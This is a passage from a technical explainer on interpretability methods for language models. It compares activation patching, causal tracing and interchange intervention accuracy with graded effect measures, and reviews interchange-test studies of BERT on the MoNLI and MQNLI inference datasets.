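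### One pair of prompts, three methods

To compare the three methods, suppose the prompts are "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the site is the vector at the last token in a middle layer. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the landmark and one for the requested fact, either the city or the country, and it uses both to look up the answer. The hypothesis is that the site corresponds to the landmark variable.

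| Method | Run that receives the Eiffel Tower value | What the experimenter records | What a strong result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | The Eiffel Tower prompt with noise on the name | How much the probability of Paris recovers | The site carries enough to bring back much of the right answer |
| Activation patching | The Colosseum prompt | How far the output moves from Rome towards Paris | The site carries something that differs between the prompts and affects the answer |
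| Interchange test | The Colosseum prompt | Whether the answer is Paris, as the algorithm predicts | The algorithm and alignment made one correct prediction |

A researcher could compute both the patching result and the interchange result from the same run here. With only this pair, the interchange test shows little more than patching does, because the answer would be Paris whether the site carried the landmark or the finished answer.

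The algorithm is useful because it makes predictions about other pairs. Suppose the base is now "The Colosseum is in the country of" and the source is still "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Without a swap, the model completes the base with "Italy" and the source with "Paris".

| What the site carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The landmark | France |
| The requested fact | Rome |
| The finished answer | Paris |
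| Nothing the network uses | Italy |

If the hypothesis is right, the network must answer France, which neither prompt produces by itself. An answer of Paris would refute the hypothesis for this site. A patching study could use the same two prompts, but France and Paris could both count as large effects if it measured only how far the output moved away from Italy.

### Importance depends on the direction of the swap

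An unchanged answer after patching isn't always a sign that the relevant information is encoded elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats it as one. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Denoising copies a value from the clean run into the corrupted one and tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a value from the corrupted run into the clean one and tests whether the behaviour depends on the original value. Despite the names, neither has to involve random noise.

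The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the experimenter swaps only A.

| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0, no effect | 0, breaks the behaviour |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1, restores the behaviour | 1, no effect |

Denoising misses A when the network needs both components, and noising misses it when either one is enough. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two measurements an interaction effect. It equals the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so it is +1 in the AND row and −1 in the OR row. It arises because a component's influence can depend on the state of the rest of the network.

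The direction of the swap can greatly change which attention heads appear most important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect in each direction and compared the two rankings. In GPT-2 Small, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose prompts differ by one word. On name completion, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt exchanged the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was 0.15.

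Papers don't always calculate an "indirect effect" the same way. Vig and colleagues keep the original input and insert the value the mediator takes under the new input, whereas Geiger and colleagues' 2025 definition starts from the new input and restores the mediator's original value.

An interchange test doesn't require choosing a direction, because neither input is treated as the clean one and a full set of ordered pairs includes every swap in both directions. An algorithm that computes A AND B predicts every result in the AND row, including the swap that has no effect. But this helps only if the researcher already suspects that the network computes AND.

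### Searching with one and testing with the other

The main advantage of patching is that it requires no algorithm. A researcher with two prompts and a measure of the output can patch each layer and token to find where the effects are largest. Heimersheim and Nanda call this exploratory patching. They recommend prompts that differ in one narrow respect, which makes it easier to tell what each component responds to. Confirmatory patching checks a proposed circuit, usually by patching many components at once, and requires prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

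An exploratory search can find only what differs between the prompts. If one prompt is a question about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other is the same question about Joe Biden, patching can find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss a component that detects that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

By contrast, an interchange test can refute a precise claim about what a site represents, but somebody has to propose the claim first, and a low score may give little idea of what to try next. Causal scrubbing, a related test from 2022, also starts from a proposed algorithm. However, it only swaps in values from inputs on which the algorithm's variable has the same value, then checks how much of its performance the network keeps.

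Some recent work combines searching and testing. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) uses patching to locate the representations involved in recalling a fact and then to check them against a structure proposed in advance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) still relies on effect sizes but addresses the problem of direction by measuring both removal and recovery on the same heads.

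The site with the largest patching effect may not be the best candidate for an interchange test. Meng and colleagues found strong effects at the last token in the final layers, which they considered unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there. In the landmark example, an interchange at such a site would probably make the model output Paris when the algorithm predicts France. A researcher looking for an intermediate variable may therefore have to skip the strongest sites and test weaker ones in earlier layers.

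## Matching the predicted answer versus measuring the size of the effect

A researcher can score the same swap with IIA or with the effect sizes common in patching studies, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Four graded measures

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

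p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Zhang and Nanda define the common measures using two runs, a clean run that shows the full behaviour and a corrupted run that receives the copied values. Let r be the answer the swap should produce and r′ a rival answer, usually the one the model gives without the swap.

- The change in probability is P(r) in the patched run minus P(r) in the corrupted run.
- The logit difference is z_r − z_r′, and the effect of a swap is the change in this number.
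- Normalised recovery is (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), usually calculated from logit differences. It is 0% if the swap changes nothing and 100% if it has the full effect.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions: Σ_j P_clean(j) × ln(P_clean(j) / P(j)). It is 0 if the two are identical, and the effect of a swap is the amount by which it falls.

A logit difference of 3.5 means that one answer is about 33 (e^3.5) times as probable as the other. The same change in logit difference can have very different effects on probability. With two possible answers, increasing the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the first answer's probability from 27% to 73%, but increasing it from 4 to 6 raises that probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

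### An 80% recovery that counts as a failure

The AND network answers True if h1 + h2 is greater than 1, so h1 + h2 − 1 can serve as the logit difference between True and False. In one of the network's failed swaps, the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and the algorithm predicts True.

| Run | h1 + h2 − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base (False, True) | −0.45 | False |
| Same base, with h1 from (True, False) | −0.05 | False |
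| Ordinary run on (True, True) | 0.05 | True |

The swap covers 0.40 of the 0.50 difference between the first and last rows, a recovery of 80%, but IIA counts it as a failure because the answer is still False. Taking h1 from (True, True) instead gives exactly 0, a recovery of 90%. That swap also fails, but only because the network treats a tie as False.

The 80% swap scores even better on KL divergence. If we convert the logit differences to probabilities, the swap removes 96% of the divergence from the run on (True, True). For small gaps, KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, so when a fifth of the gap remains, about a twenty-fifth of the divergence remains.

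The clean run in this calculation uses an ordinary input on which both variables are True, chosen by following the algorithm. Most patching studies would use the source run instead, because the usual formula assumes that the swap should reproduce the source's answer. Here, the swap should produce an answer that neither the base nor the source gives. The source (True, False) has a value of −0.50, so using it as the clean run would give 0.40 / −0.05, or −800%.

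If the algorithm predicts no change, the reference can be the base itself, so recovery has a zero denominator and is undefined. For example, copying h1 from (True, False) into a run on (True, True) lowers the total from 1.05 to 1.00, so the answer wrongly changes to False. IIA counts this failure, but an average recovery cannot include it.

### A large shift towards the wrong answer

A swap can also produce a large change in logit difference while a third answer wins. In the landmark example, the base is "The Colosseum is in the country of", the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the algorithm predicts France. Suppose there are only three possible answers, with these invented logits:

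| Run | France | Italy | Paris | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 9 | 1 | Italy |
| Patched | 7 | 3 | 9 | Paris |
| Reference, "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | 9 | 3 | 5 | France |

The graded measures disagree widely about how well the swap worked:

| Measure | Base | Patched | Reference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, France minus Italy | −6 | 4 | 6 | 83% |
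| Probability of France | 0.2% | 11.9% | 98.0% | 12% |
| KL divergence from the reference | 5.92 | 2.00 | 0 | 66% |

IIA scores this as a failure, which correctly counts against the claim that the site carries only the landmark. The logit difference does not reveal the problem because it leaves out the logit for Paris.

Including Paris in the comparison doesn't necessarily help. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which compares ways of scoring circuits, defines the logit difference as the average logit of the correct answers minus the average logit of the other valid ones. Here that gives 7 − (3 + 9)/2 = 1, which is positive even though Paris has the highest logit. The paper's probability difference sums the probabilities in each group instead, which gives 12% − 88%, or −76 percentage points.

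IIA has a similar weakness because it depends on which answers the experimenter allows. If only country names are allowed, France scores higher than Italy and the same run counts as a success. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* takes the set of answers from the dataset, which prevents a researcher from choosing answers that favour a particular circuit.

A smaller set of possible answers can also make success by chance more likely. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports an example from steering, in which researchers change a model's internal features to push it towards a target answer. The score was the share of cases in which the target's logit rose above its normal level at any point in the output. Labelled features scored 92% on both datasets, while random features scored 29% on the first and 89% on the second, which was about books. The paper attributes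 the high random score to the smaller set of answers and to authors' distinctive signatures.

Damage to the network can also look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can improve because the right answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's logit falls, so they recommend checking the logits of individual answers. In the example above, a patch that made all three logits equal would raise the logit difference from −6 to 0, a recovery of 50%, although the model's output would no longer favor any answer.

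KL divergence doesn't reliably solve this problem. With only three answers, equal logits give a divergence of 0.99, which is better than the 2.00 after the actual swap. If the model instead spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, the divergence would be 10.7, much worse than the base's 5.92.

### Shared effects and misleading averages

A threshold can hide an effect that several sites share. Suppose a base run has a logit difference of −3 and each of three sites adds 2 when swapped. Swapping one site gives −1, so each has an IIA of 0% on this pair, but swapping all three gives 3, which produces the predicted answer. Recovery is 33% for each site and 100% for all three. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a threshold can also make one site seem responsible for the whole effect because its small contribution happens to push the output over the threshold.

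Which score is more useful depends on the claim. From an IIA of 0%, a researcher can correctly reject the hypothesis that one of these sites holds the whole variable. The 33% recovery is a reason to test the sites together.

Average recovery is sensitive to small denominators. Suppose the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 4 on three prompts and 0.1 on a fourth, and a swap raises the logit difference by 1 on each. Recovery is 25% on the first three prompts and 1,000% on the fourth, so the average is 269%. Dividing the total change by the total gap instead gives 33%.

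*A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in language models, averages the reference logit differences over all prompts, which makes a tiny denominator less likely. But this gives prompts with large gaps more influence, whereas IIA gives every swap the same weight. For example, if nine prompts have a gap of 2 and don't recover at all, while a tenth has a gap of 20 and recovers fully, the combined recovery is 20/38, or 53%.

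Recovery exceeds 100% if the patched output goes beyond the clean one, and it is negative if the output moves the wrong way. Asiaee sets values above 100% to 100% and negative values to 0%, because his confidence intervals require bounded scores. This clipping can change the average. If half of the swaps have a recovery of 50% and the other half have −50%, the unclipped average is 0%, but the clipped average is 25%.

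### What changes when researchers change the measure

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice of measure affects which parts of a model look important. In GPT-2 XL, they restored MLP outputs at every token of factual prompts, five layers at a time. They then divided the total effect at the last token of the subject's name by the total effect at the name's middle tokens.

| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
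|---|---|---|
| Replaced the name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. With noise, the two measures even ranked the tokens differently. Meng and colleagues had used probability when they concluded that models retrieve facts at the last token of the name, so their choice of measure may have made that location look more special than it is.

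Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues had found two such attention heads on the name-completion task. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, the probability of the original right answer fell to an average of 3%. A patch could therefore lower it by at most 3 points on average, and a head had to lower it by about 2.7 points to count as important. One of the two heads lowered it by only 2.2 points, so probability missed that head, while logit difference and KL divergence detected both. With three unrelated names, the probability was only 0.05% before patching, and probability missed both heads.

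Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for finding important components. Logit difference cancels out the effect of a head that raises the scores of all names equally. Such a head would otherwise look like part of the mechanism for choosing between names. Their experiments looked at where a behaviour happens in models with up to 6 billion weights, so they don't show that logit difference is better for testing an algorithm.

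Heimersheim and Nanda reach a similar conclusion from practical experience. In their GPT-2 Medium example, the rank of the right answer changed only around layer 15, when it rose the last two positions to the top. A modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 then produced a jump in probability, and the probability barely changed after layer 18. Judging by rank or probability alone would have suggested that different layers mattered most. They trust logit difference most in exploratory searches, but consider accuracy reasonable for confirming a proposed circuit.

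Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, scored the same swaps both ways. They used pairs of name-completion prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. The swap was supposed to transfer information about the repeated name's position, so that GPT-2 Small would choose the repeated name instead of the correct one. Both prompts in a pair had the same correct answer, so the source run couldn't serve as the clean run.

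They therefore measured how much of the original logit difference disappeared. On this scale, 100% means the two names are tied on average. A complete reversal, with an equally strong preference for the repeated name, would score 200%.

| What they swapped at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Share of swaps that produced the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
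| One learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Direction that most affects later attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole vector after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in that vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Both measures rank the swaps in the same order, but they differ greatly on the second row. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components often contribute to one signal. They argue that a component which consistently removes half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself, because three such components together would change it reliably.

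The second row fits this argument poorly. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the low share of changed answers is the less misleading of the two numbers here. The third row shows another problem with averages. The average preference had reversed, but the model produced the repeated name in fewer than half of the swaps. A few very large shifts could explain this, and so could swaps in which a third token scored highest.

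Asiaee's tests on handwritten digits show that the choice of measure sometimes makes little difference. He compared a network with a compressed version of it, using IIA and two measures of distance between outputs, one of which was KL divergence. He limited the distances to between 0 and 1 and subtracted their averages from 1, so that higher scores meant closer agreement. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, all three scores were between 94% and 99%, and their confidence intervals overlapped. At 50%, IIA was 67.4% and the KL score was 57.8%, and their intervals did not overlap.

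### One construction with interchangeable parts

Geiger and colleagues' framework for approximate abstraction covers both IIA and the graded measures. For either, the experimenter chooses a distribution of interventions and a summary statistic, usually the average. The graded measures compare probabilities, logits or whole distributions instead of marking each result right or wrong as IIA does.

Their arithmetic example shows how much these choices matter. It compares ordinary addition with a simpler model that rounds numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. For 17 + 25, ordinary addition gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model gives 10 + 20 = 30. The error is 10 for the 45% of last-digit pairs that add up to ten or more and 0 for the rest, so the average error is 4.5. On the same comparisons, exact matching would give a score of 55%, and using the maximum error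 instead of the average would give 10.

The measures share a construction, but in practice one can't simply replace the other. An algorithm that outputs "France" doesn't predict a particular logit difference, so a graded score needs either a reference run or a high-level model that predicts a number. Using a reference run also assumes that a successful swap should make the network as confident as it is on an ordinary input.

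### Scores to report together

Running the network takes far more computing time than calculating a score, so researchers can compute several measures from the same patched runs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a table with one row per experiment and one column per measure. For an interchange test, the most useful entries are:

- IIA, with the set of allowed answers and the rule for ties, and separate scores for pairs in which the answer should and shouldn't change
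- the average logit difference in the base, patched and reference runs, so that readers can see the numbers behind any recovery percentage
- the logits of the predicted answer and the base's answer separately, and how often a third answer wins
- the median and range of recovery before any clipping, along with the average
- KL divergence over all tokens, if the explanation is supposed to cover the whole output and not only the choice between a few answers

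If IIA is low but recovery is high, these figures help distinguish the possible causes. If swaps often stop just short of the threshold, testing more sites together is a reasonable next step. If a third answer often wins, as Paris does in the landmark example, this suggests that the site carries something other than the proposed variable.

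## Two early studies of natural language inference

The first two studies to test algorithms with interchange interventions came before IIA. Both ran every swap within a collection of inputs and looked for a large group of inputs on which all the swaps agreed with the algorithm. Neither used a graded effect size as its main result.

Both studies concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For example, "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running", contradicts "No animal is running", and is neutral towards "A brown dog is running", which may or may not be true. The task suits interchange tests because linguists have algorithms that compute the answer from the relations between individual words.

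### One changed word, with or without "not"

In 2020, Geiger and colleagues built a dataset called MoNLI to find out whether networks learn how negation interacts with word meaning. They took sentences from SNLI, a large general-purpose inference dataset, and replaced one noun with a broader or narrower term. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" became "The three children are not holding flowers". Each replacement gives two examples, one in each direction. The sentence about plants entails the one about flowers, while the reverse pair is neutral. Without "not", the two labels would be reversed.

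MoNLI has 2,678 examples, of which 1,202 contain "not" and 1,476 don't. Half of the labels are entailment and half are neutral. An algorithm with one intermediate variable, lexrel (short for lexical relation), labels every example correctly. Lexrel is either narrower-to-broader or broader-to-narrower. The algorithm reverses it if the sentences contain "not", then outputs "entailment" if the result is narrower-to-broader and "neutral" otherwise. Changing lexrel therefore always changes the output.

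After training on SNLI alone, BERT labelled 94.4% of the examples without "not" correctly but only 2.2% of those with it, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It answered as if "not" weren't there. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, but adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples to the training data hardly changed the result.

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on some of MoNLI's negated examples and tested it on 200 others, built on different words. BERT scored 90.0%, and its accuracy on SNLI fell only slightly, from 90.8% to 90.5%. ESIM, an older network designed for inference, scored 96.2% on the negated examples, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9% to 56.9%. A version of BERT with no pretraining scored 62.3% on the negated examples, which suggests the dataset contains some statistical clues to the answers.

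A network that had memorized the answer for each negated word pair would have failed on the new words, so BERT had learned something more general. But Geiger and colleagues considered this success weak evidence about BERT's internal computation.

### Seven million swaps at one site

The researchers considered 36 possible sites for lexrel: the vectors in each of BERT's 12 layers at the changed word in the premise, the changed word in the hypothesis, and BERT's classification token. Probes did little to narrow the choice, since they could decode lexrel at 34 of the 36 sites and the final answer at 32.

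Testing every ordered pair of examples at one site takes 2,678² swaps, or about 7.2 million. Testing all 36 sites would have taken about 258 million, too many for the researchers to run. They ran a random selection of swaps at each site, then ran all 7.2 million at the site where the successes clustered most, which was the layer 3 vector above the changed word in the hypothesis.

To find the inputs on which the algorithm held, they treated the examples as points in a graph. An edge joins two examples if the algorithm correctly predicts the swap in both directions. A clique is a group of points in which an edge joins every pair, so the algorithm correctly predicts every swap within it, and the group is called an interchange-consistent subset of the inputs. If all of MoNLI had formed a single clique, the algorithm would have passed every swap at this site.

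Nobody knows a fast way to find the largest clique in every large graph, so the researchers used a greedy search:

1. Delete the example with the fewest edges on which the swap changes the answer, and repeat until every remaining example has at least a minimum number of them.
2. Delete the example with the fewest edges of any kind, and repeat until only a clique is left.

They tried minimums from 1 to 10 and kept the best results. The search found four cliques with no examples in common, containing 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Together they cover 245 examples, or about 9% of MoNLI.

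The first step prevents the search from choosing a set of examples that all have the same relation, because every swap in such a set would succeed even at a site with no effect.

### Chance and other rival explanations

Geiger and colleagues compared the cliques with what they would expect if swaps had a random effect on BERT's answer. In a graph with n points, where each possible edge exists with a probability of 50%, the expected number of cliques with k points is:

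C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. A group of k points is a clique if all k(k−1)/2 of its pairs have an edge. With 2,678 examples, there are about 10⁵² groups of 21, and each has a probability of about 10⁻⁶³ of being a clique. The expected number of cliques of that size is therefore about 10⁻¹¹, below the paper's stated limit of 10⁻⁸ for cliques of more than 20. The assumption that each pair has an edge with probability 1/2 also overestimates how often cliques would arise by chance. If swaps made BERT's answer a coin flip, both directions would agree with the algorithm only a quarter of the time.

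Random answers therefore can't explain a clique of 98, but a site can have a systematic effect and still carry the wrong information. The table shows the results that three kinds of site would produce in a network that labels every MoNLI example correctly.

| What the site carries | When a swap succeeds | Largest clique | Both relations present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | The two examples have the same relation | 1,339 | No |
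| The finished answer | Both examples contain "not", or neither does | 1,476 | Yes |
| lexrel | Always | 2,678 | Yes |

A serious alternative is that the chosen site carries the finished answer rather than lexrel, the relation between the words, because the probes could also read the answer there. In examples without "not", lexrel and the answer are the same, so no swap between two such examples can distinguish them. A clique therefore supports lexrel over the answer only if it mixes examples with and without "not". A site that carried the answer would produce a clique 15 times as large as the one the researchers found.

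Most of the paper's caveats are about what the search might have missed. BERT might follow the algorithm on a larger subset that the greedy search didn't find, or at one of the 35 sites that the researchers tested only partially. It might store lexrel in different places for different inputs. Whole vectors might be too coarse, and the experiment would then have to swap individual neurons.

They also noticed that the 98 examples used only 13 of MoNLI's 69 narrower words. They took this as a sign that the subset was a coherent area of meaning rather than a random collection, and concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" a theory of word relations and negation. That is a fair reading, but it needs another test, such as writing new sentences with the same 13 words and swapping between them. If those swaps also succeeded, the algorithm would explain how BERT handles a recognisable part of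 the language. If they failed, the subset would be little more than a list of examples that happened to agree.

### A tree of relations between phrases

The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues used a harder dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI). Every sentence follows the same template, with a quantifier, adjective and noun for the subject, an optional "does not", an adverb and a verb, then a quantifier, adjective and noun for the object. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no". For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". The adjectives and the adverb are optional, and a placeholder fills any empty position so that the words of the premise and hypothesis line up.

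Individual word meanings are trivial in MQNLI, because two different nouns or verbs in the same position are always unrelated. The difficulty comes from how quantifiers, negations and modifiers combine.

The algorithm that labels the examples is structured as a tree. It compares the two sentences word by word, then combines the results into relations between larger and larger phrases. If the premise contains "stale bread" and the hypothesis "bread", the algorithm determines that the premise's object is narrower. It combines this with the relation between the verbs and the effect of the quantifiers, and continues up the tree until it has the relation between the whole sentences.

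BERT scored 88.5% on the hardest version of the test. A BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, scored 46.3%, although it had learned the training examples almost perfectly. BERT without pretraining reached about 49%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did so well because it had learned something like the tree.

The researchers had also trained both networks on isolated pairs of phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", labelled with the relation between them. Without this extra training, BERT's score on the test fell to 54.5%. A positive answer would therefore be less surprising, because BERT had already practised judging phrases. The training didn't require BERT to make the same judgements within a full sentence, or to store them at any particular site. But the study can't show that BERT would discover the tree from labelled sentences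 alone.

### One variable at a time

Geiger and colleagues tested the tree one position at a time. For each word or phrase position, they wrote a simplified algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which records the relation between the two sentences at that position. The algorithm does everything else in one final step. For example, the algorithm for the object noun phrase computes the relation between the two object phrases from the adjective and noun in each, then combines that relation with the rest of the input.

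Suppose the source has "bread" in the premise and "stale bread" in the hypothesis, so its object relation is broader-to-narrower. The table shows what the algorithm predicts for two bases.

| Base premise | Base hypothesis | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some baker eats some stale bread | Some baker eats some bread | Entailment | Neutral |
| Some baker eats some stale bread | Some lawyer eats some bread | Neutral | Neutral |

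The swap changes the variable in both rows but the answer only in the first, so only the first pair is impactful. In the second row, the subjects are unrelated and the answer stays neutral whatever the objects are. In MoNLI, by contrast, a change in lexrel always changes the answer.

For each network, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples that it had labelled correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs. They ran interchange interventions on every pair at dozens of candidate sites for each variable and drew the same kind of graph as in 2020. The score for a site was the size of the largest clique with at least one impactful edge. The table shows the best site's score for each variable, as a percentage of the 1,000 examples.

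| Relation that the variable records | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Everything after the subject | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Verbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Verbs with their adverbs | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Object nouns | 8.8% | 0.7% |
| Adverbs | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| Object quantifiers | 7.3% | 0.9% |
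| Subject adjectives | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The best result by far was for the object noun phrase, with a clique of 383 examples at the layer 4 vector above the premise's object adjective. Probes had found the same relation at nearly every site the researchers considered, but the swaps gave evidence of it at only a few.

The 2020 formula gives a rough estimate of what chance would produce. In a random graph with 1,000 points and half of the possible edges, the largest clique usually has about 15 points, or 1.5% of the total. The BiLSTM's results are similar, ranging from 4 to 25 examples, while BERT's lowest result is 55.

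Picking the best of dozens of sites doesn't raise this baseline much. A random graph contains an average of about 0.03 cliques with 16 points, so the largest clique in 50 such graphs might have 16 points, far fewer than 383. The researchers also searched for the best site in both networks, so the search alone can't account for the gap between them. Something systematic was happening in BERT, though we can't tell what from the score alone.

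### Twenty-two altered algorithms

To check that the object noun phrase was the right variable, the researchers changed which words fed into it. In ten variants they removed one or two of the four words, and in twelve they added another word. Every variant produced a smaller clique than the original's 38.3%.

| Words that feed into the variable | Largest clique |
|---|---|
| All four object words (the original) | 38.3% |
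| The four, plus the premise's subject noun | 37.2% |
| The four, plus the premise's verb | 35.6% |
| Only the premise's object adjective and noun | 31.9% |
| Only the two object nouns | 8.8% |

This is good evidence that the adjectives matter, since removing both cut the clique to less than a quarter of its size. Some other comparisons are much closer. Adding the premise's subject noun shrank the clique by only 11 examples out of 1,000, and the paper gives no margin of error, so another sample might reverse the order.

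The fourth row is more of a problem because a variable that depends only on the premise can't record how the premise relates to the hypothesis, yet it still fits 31.9% of the examples. The case for the object noun phrase therefore rests much more on the 6.4-point difference between 38.3% and 31.9% than on the 38.3% itself.

### What one impactful edge guarantees

Geiger and colleagues gave two reasons for scoring each site by its largest clique containing an impactful edge. First, the algorithm is fully an abstraction of the network on a clique, whereas a simple count of edges had no such theoretical support. Second, the impactful edge guarantees that the network uses the site. The swap it represents changes the algorithm's answer, and the network's answer matches the algorithm's before and after the swap, so the network's answer must change too.

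The guarantee is much weaker for MQNLI than for MoNLI. Any two MoNLI examples with different relations make an impactful pair, so a clique of 98 with one impactful edge must have at least 97 impactful edges. An MQNLI clique of 383 has 73,153 edges, but the rule requires only one to be impactful, and for the others the correct result might be no change in the output.

That is the worst case, and the real clique may well contain thousands of impactful edges. The researchers also calculated how often the impactful swaps succeeded at each site, which better indicates whether a site has the predicted effect. But their main result was clique size, which doesn't show how often the network had to change its answer.

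Even a clique full of impactful edges can support the wrong variable. For example, a site in the network that adds three digits might carry x + y + z when the hypothesis is that it carries x + y. After a swap, the network outputs the source's total, while the algorithm outputs the source's x + y plus the base's z. These agree whenever the base and source have the same third digit, so all 100 inputs that end in 3 form a clique, and most of the swaps within it are impactful.

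In this example, a false hypothesis holds perfectly on 10% of the inputs, a larger share than BERT achieved for six of the 13 variables. It holds because z never varies within that group, so x + y can't be distinguished from x + y + z. A search for large cliques tends to find such groups, since it keeps inputs that agree and discards the ones that would reveal the difference.

The perfect agreement within a clique is thus a product of the search. Only the clique's size and composition are evidence, and they don't show whether the algorithm would work for a new sentence. To test that, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which new inputs belong to the subset, like the 13 words in the MoNLI study, and a figure such as "11.4% of 1,000 examples" doesn't provide one.

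The 13 percentages also come from 13 separate cliques, which may share few examples. The 383 examples for the object noun phrase and the 214 for negation, for instance, might not overlap at all. The table therefore doesn't show that BERT runs the whole tree on any one sentence, and the paper claims only that BERT partially realises it.

### Why the share of successful swaps became the usual score

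When Geiger and colleagues introduced IIA in 2022, they counted the successful swaps over all pairs and no longer looked for a subset. One advantage is that a few failures lower the score only slightly. Suppose 1,000 inputs form 500 couples, and swaps fail only between the two members of a couple. Then 1,000 of the million swaps fail, so IIA is 99.9%. But no clique can contain both members of a couple, so the largest clique covers only 50% of the inputs.

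A small clique can therefore accompany a very high IIA or a very low one. The clique of 383 guarantees 383² = 146,689 successful swaps, about 15% of the million, but more than 99% of swaps could succeed without producing a larger one.

The clique score also depends on the sample size. In random graphs where half of all pairs have an edge, the largest clique contains about 1.5% of the points when there are 1,000 points, but only 0.2% when there are 10,000. A researcher can estimate IIA from a few thousand random swaps, whereas computing the clique score requires running every swap within a set of inputs and then searching for the largest clique, which the search may miss.

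IIA also suited the 2022 paper because the share of successful swaps measures fairly directly what training on swaps is trying to improve.

The theoretical objection to counting edges also no longer held once the theory of approximate abstraction included IIA, and Geiger and colleagues could cite that theory by 2023. Unlike IIA, cliques show which inputs the algorithm explains, and researchers returned to consistent subsets in 2026.

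### Later results on the same datasets

In the 2022 paper, Geiger and colleagues used MQNLI again but chose a different variable, the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects. They trained BERT on swaps at the premise's verb so that its answers would match the algorithm's. When the site was in layer 6 or later, BERT reached nearly 100% accuracy on both ordinary examples and swaps. BERT can therefore hold such a relation at a single site if it is trained to do so.

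A network can be accurate without having a high IIA, though. The version trained on extra examples instead of swaps had near-perfect accuracy but a very low IIA. The modest cliques in the 2021 study may likewise mean that the network mostly solved the task in some other way, or that it stored the relations somewhere the researchers didn't look.

On MoNLI, the distributed interchanges of 2023 matched lexrel far better than the 2020 swaps had, reaching an IIA of 100% at layer 9 without selecting a subset of examples. Geiger and colleagues had changed several things at once: they fine-tuned a different copy of BERT, used the classification token instead of the hypothesis word, and swapped learned directions of the vector. The directions seem to have mattered a great deal, because IIA fell to 47% when the researchers replaced them with the closest matching set of whole neurons. The suspicion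 in 2020 that whole vectors were too coarse was probably right, but swapping individual neurons did not solve the problem.

The 2023 study found that the directions for lexrel encoded the two words separately, which also casts some doubt on what information the 2020 site carried. An algorithm whose variable was the identity of a single word scored between 93% and 96% at the same layer, close to lexrel's 100%.

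A site that encodes only a word's identity can easily appear to encode a relation between words. Suppose the base has "elms" in the premise and "trees" in the hypothesis, the source has "trees" in the premise and "pines" in the hypothesis, and neither example contains "not". Under the algorithm, swapping lexrel changes the answer from entailment to neutral. If the site instead encoded only the hypothesis word, the swap would pair "elms" with "pines", and the answer would also be neutral.

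Adding "not" to the base separates the two explanations. The algorithm then predicts entailment after the swap, because "not" reverses the broader-to-narrower relation. A site that carried only the word should still give neutral, because "not planting elms" doesn't entail "not planting pines". The more such negated bases the 98-example subset contains, the better it supports the lexrel explanation.

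## Equality and arithmetic networks

Equality and arithmetic tasks are easier to study than language inference because a short program gives the right answer for every input. The handmade shape-matching network gives the predicted output after every swap, but networks trained on such tasks had more mixed results.

### Where the equality task comes from

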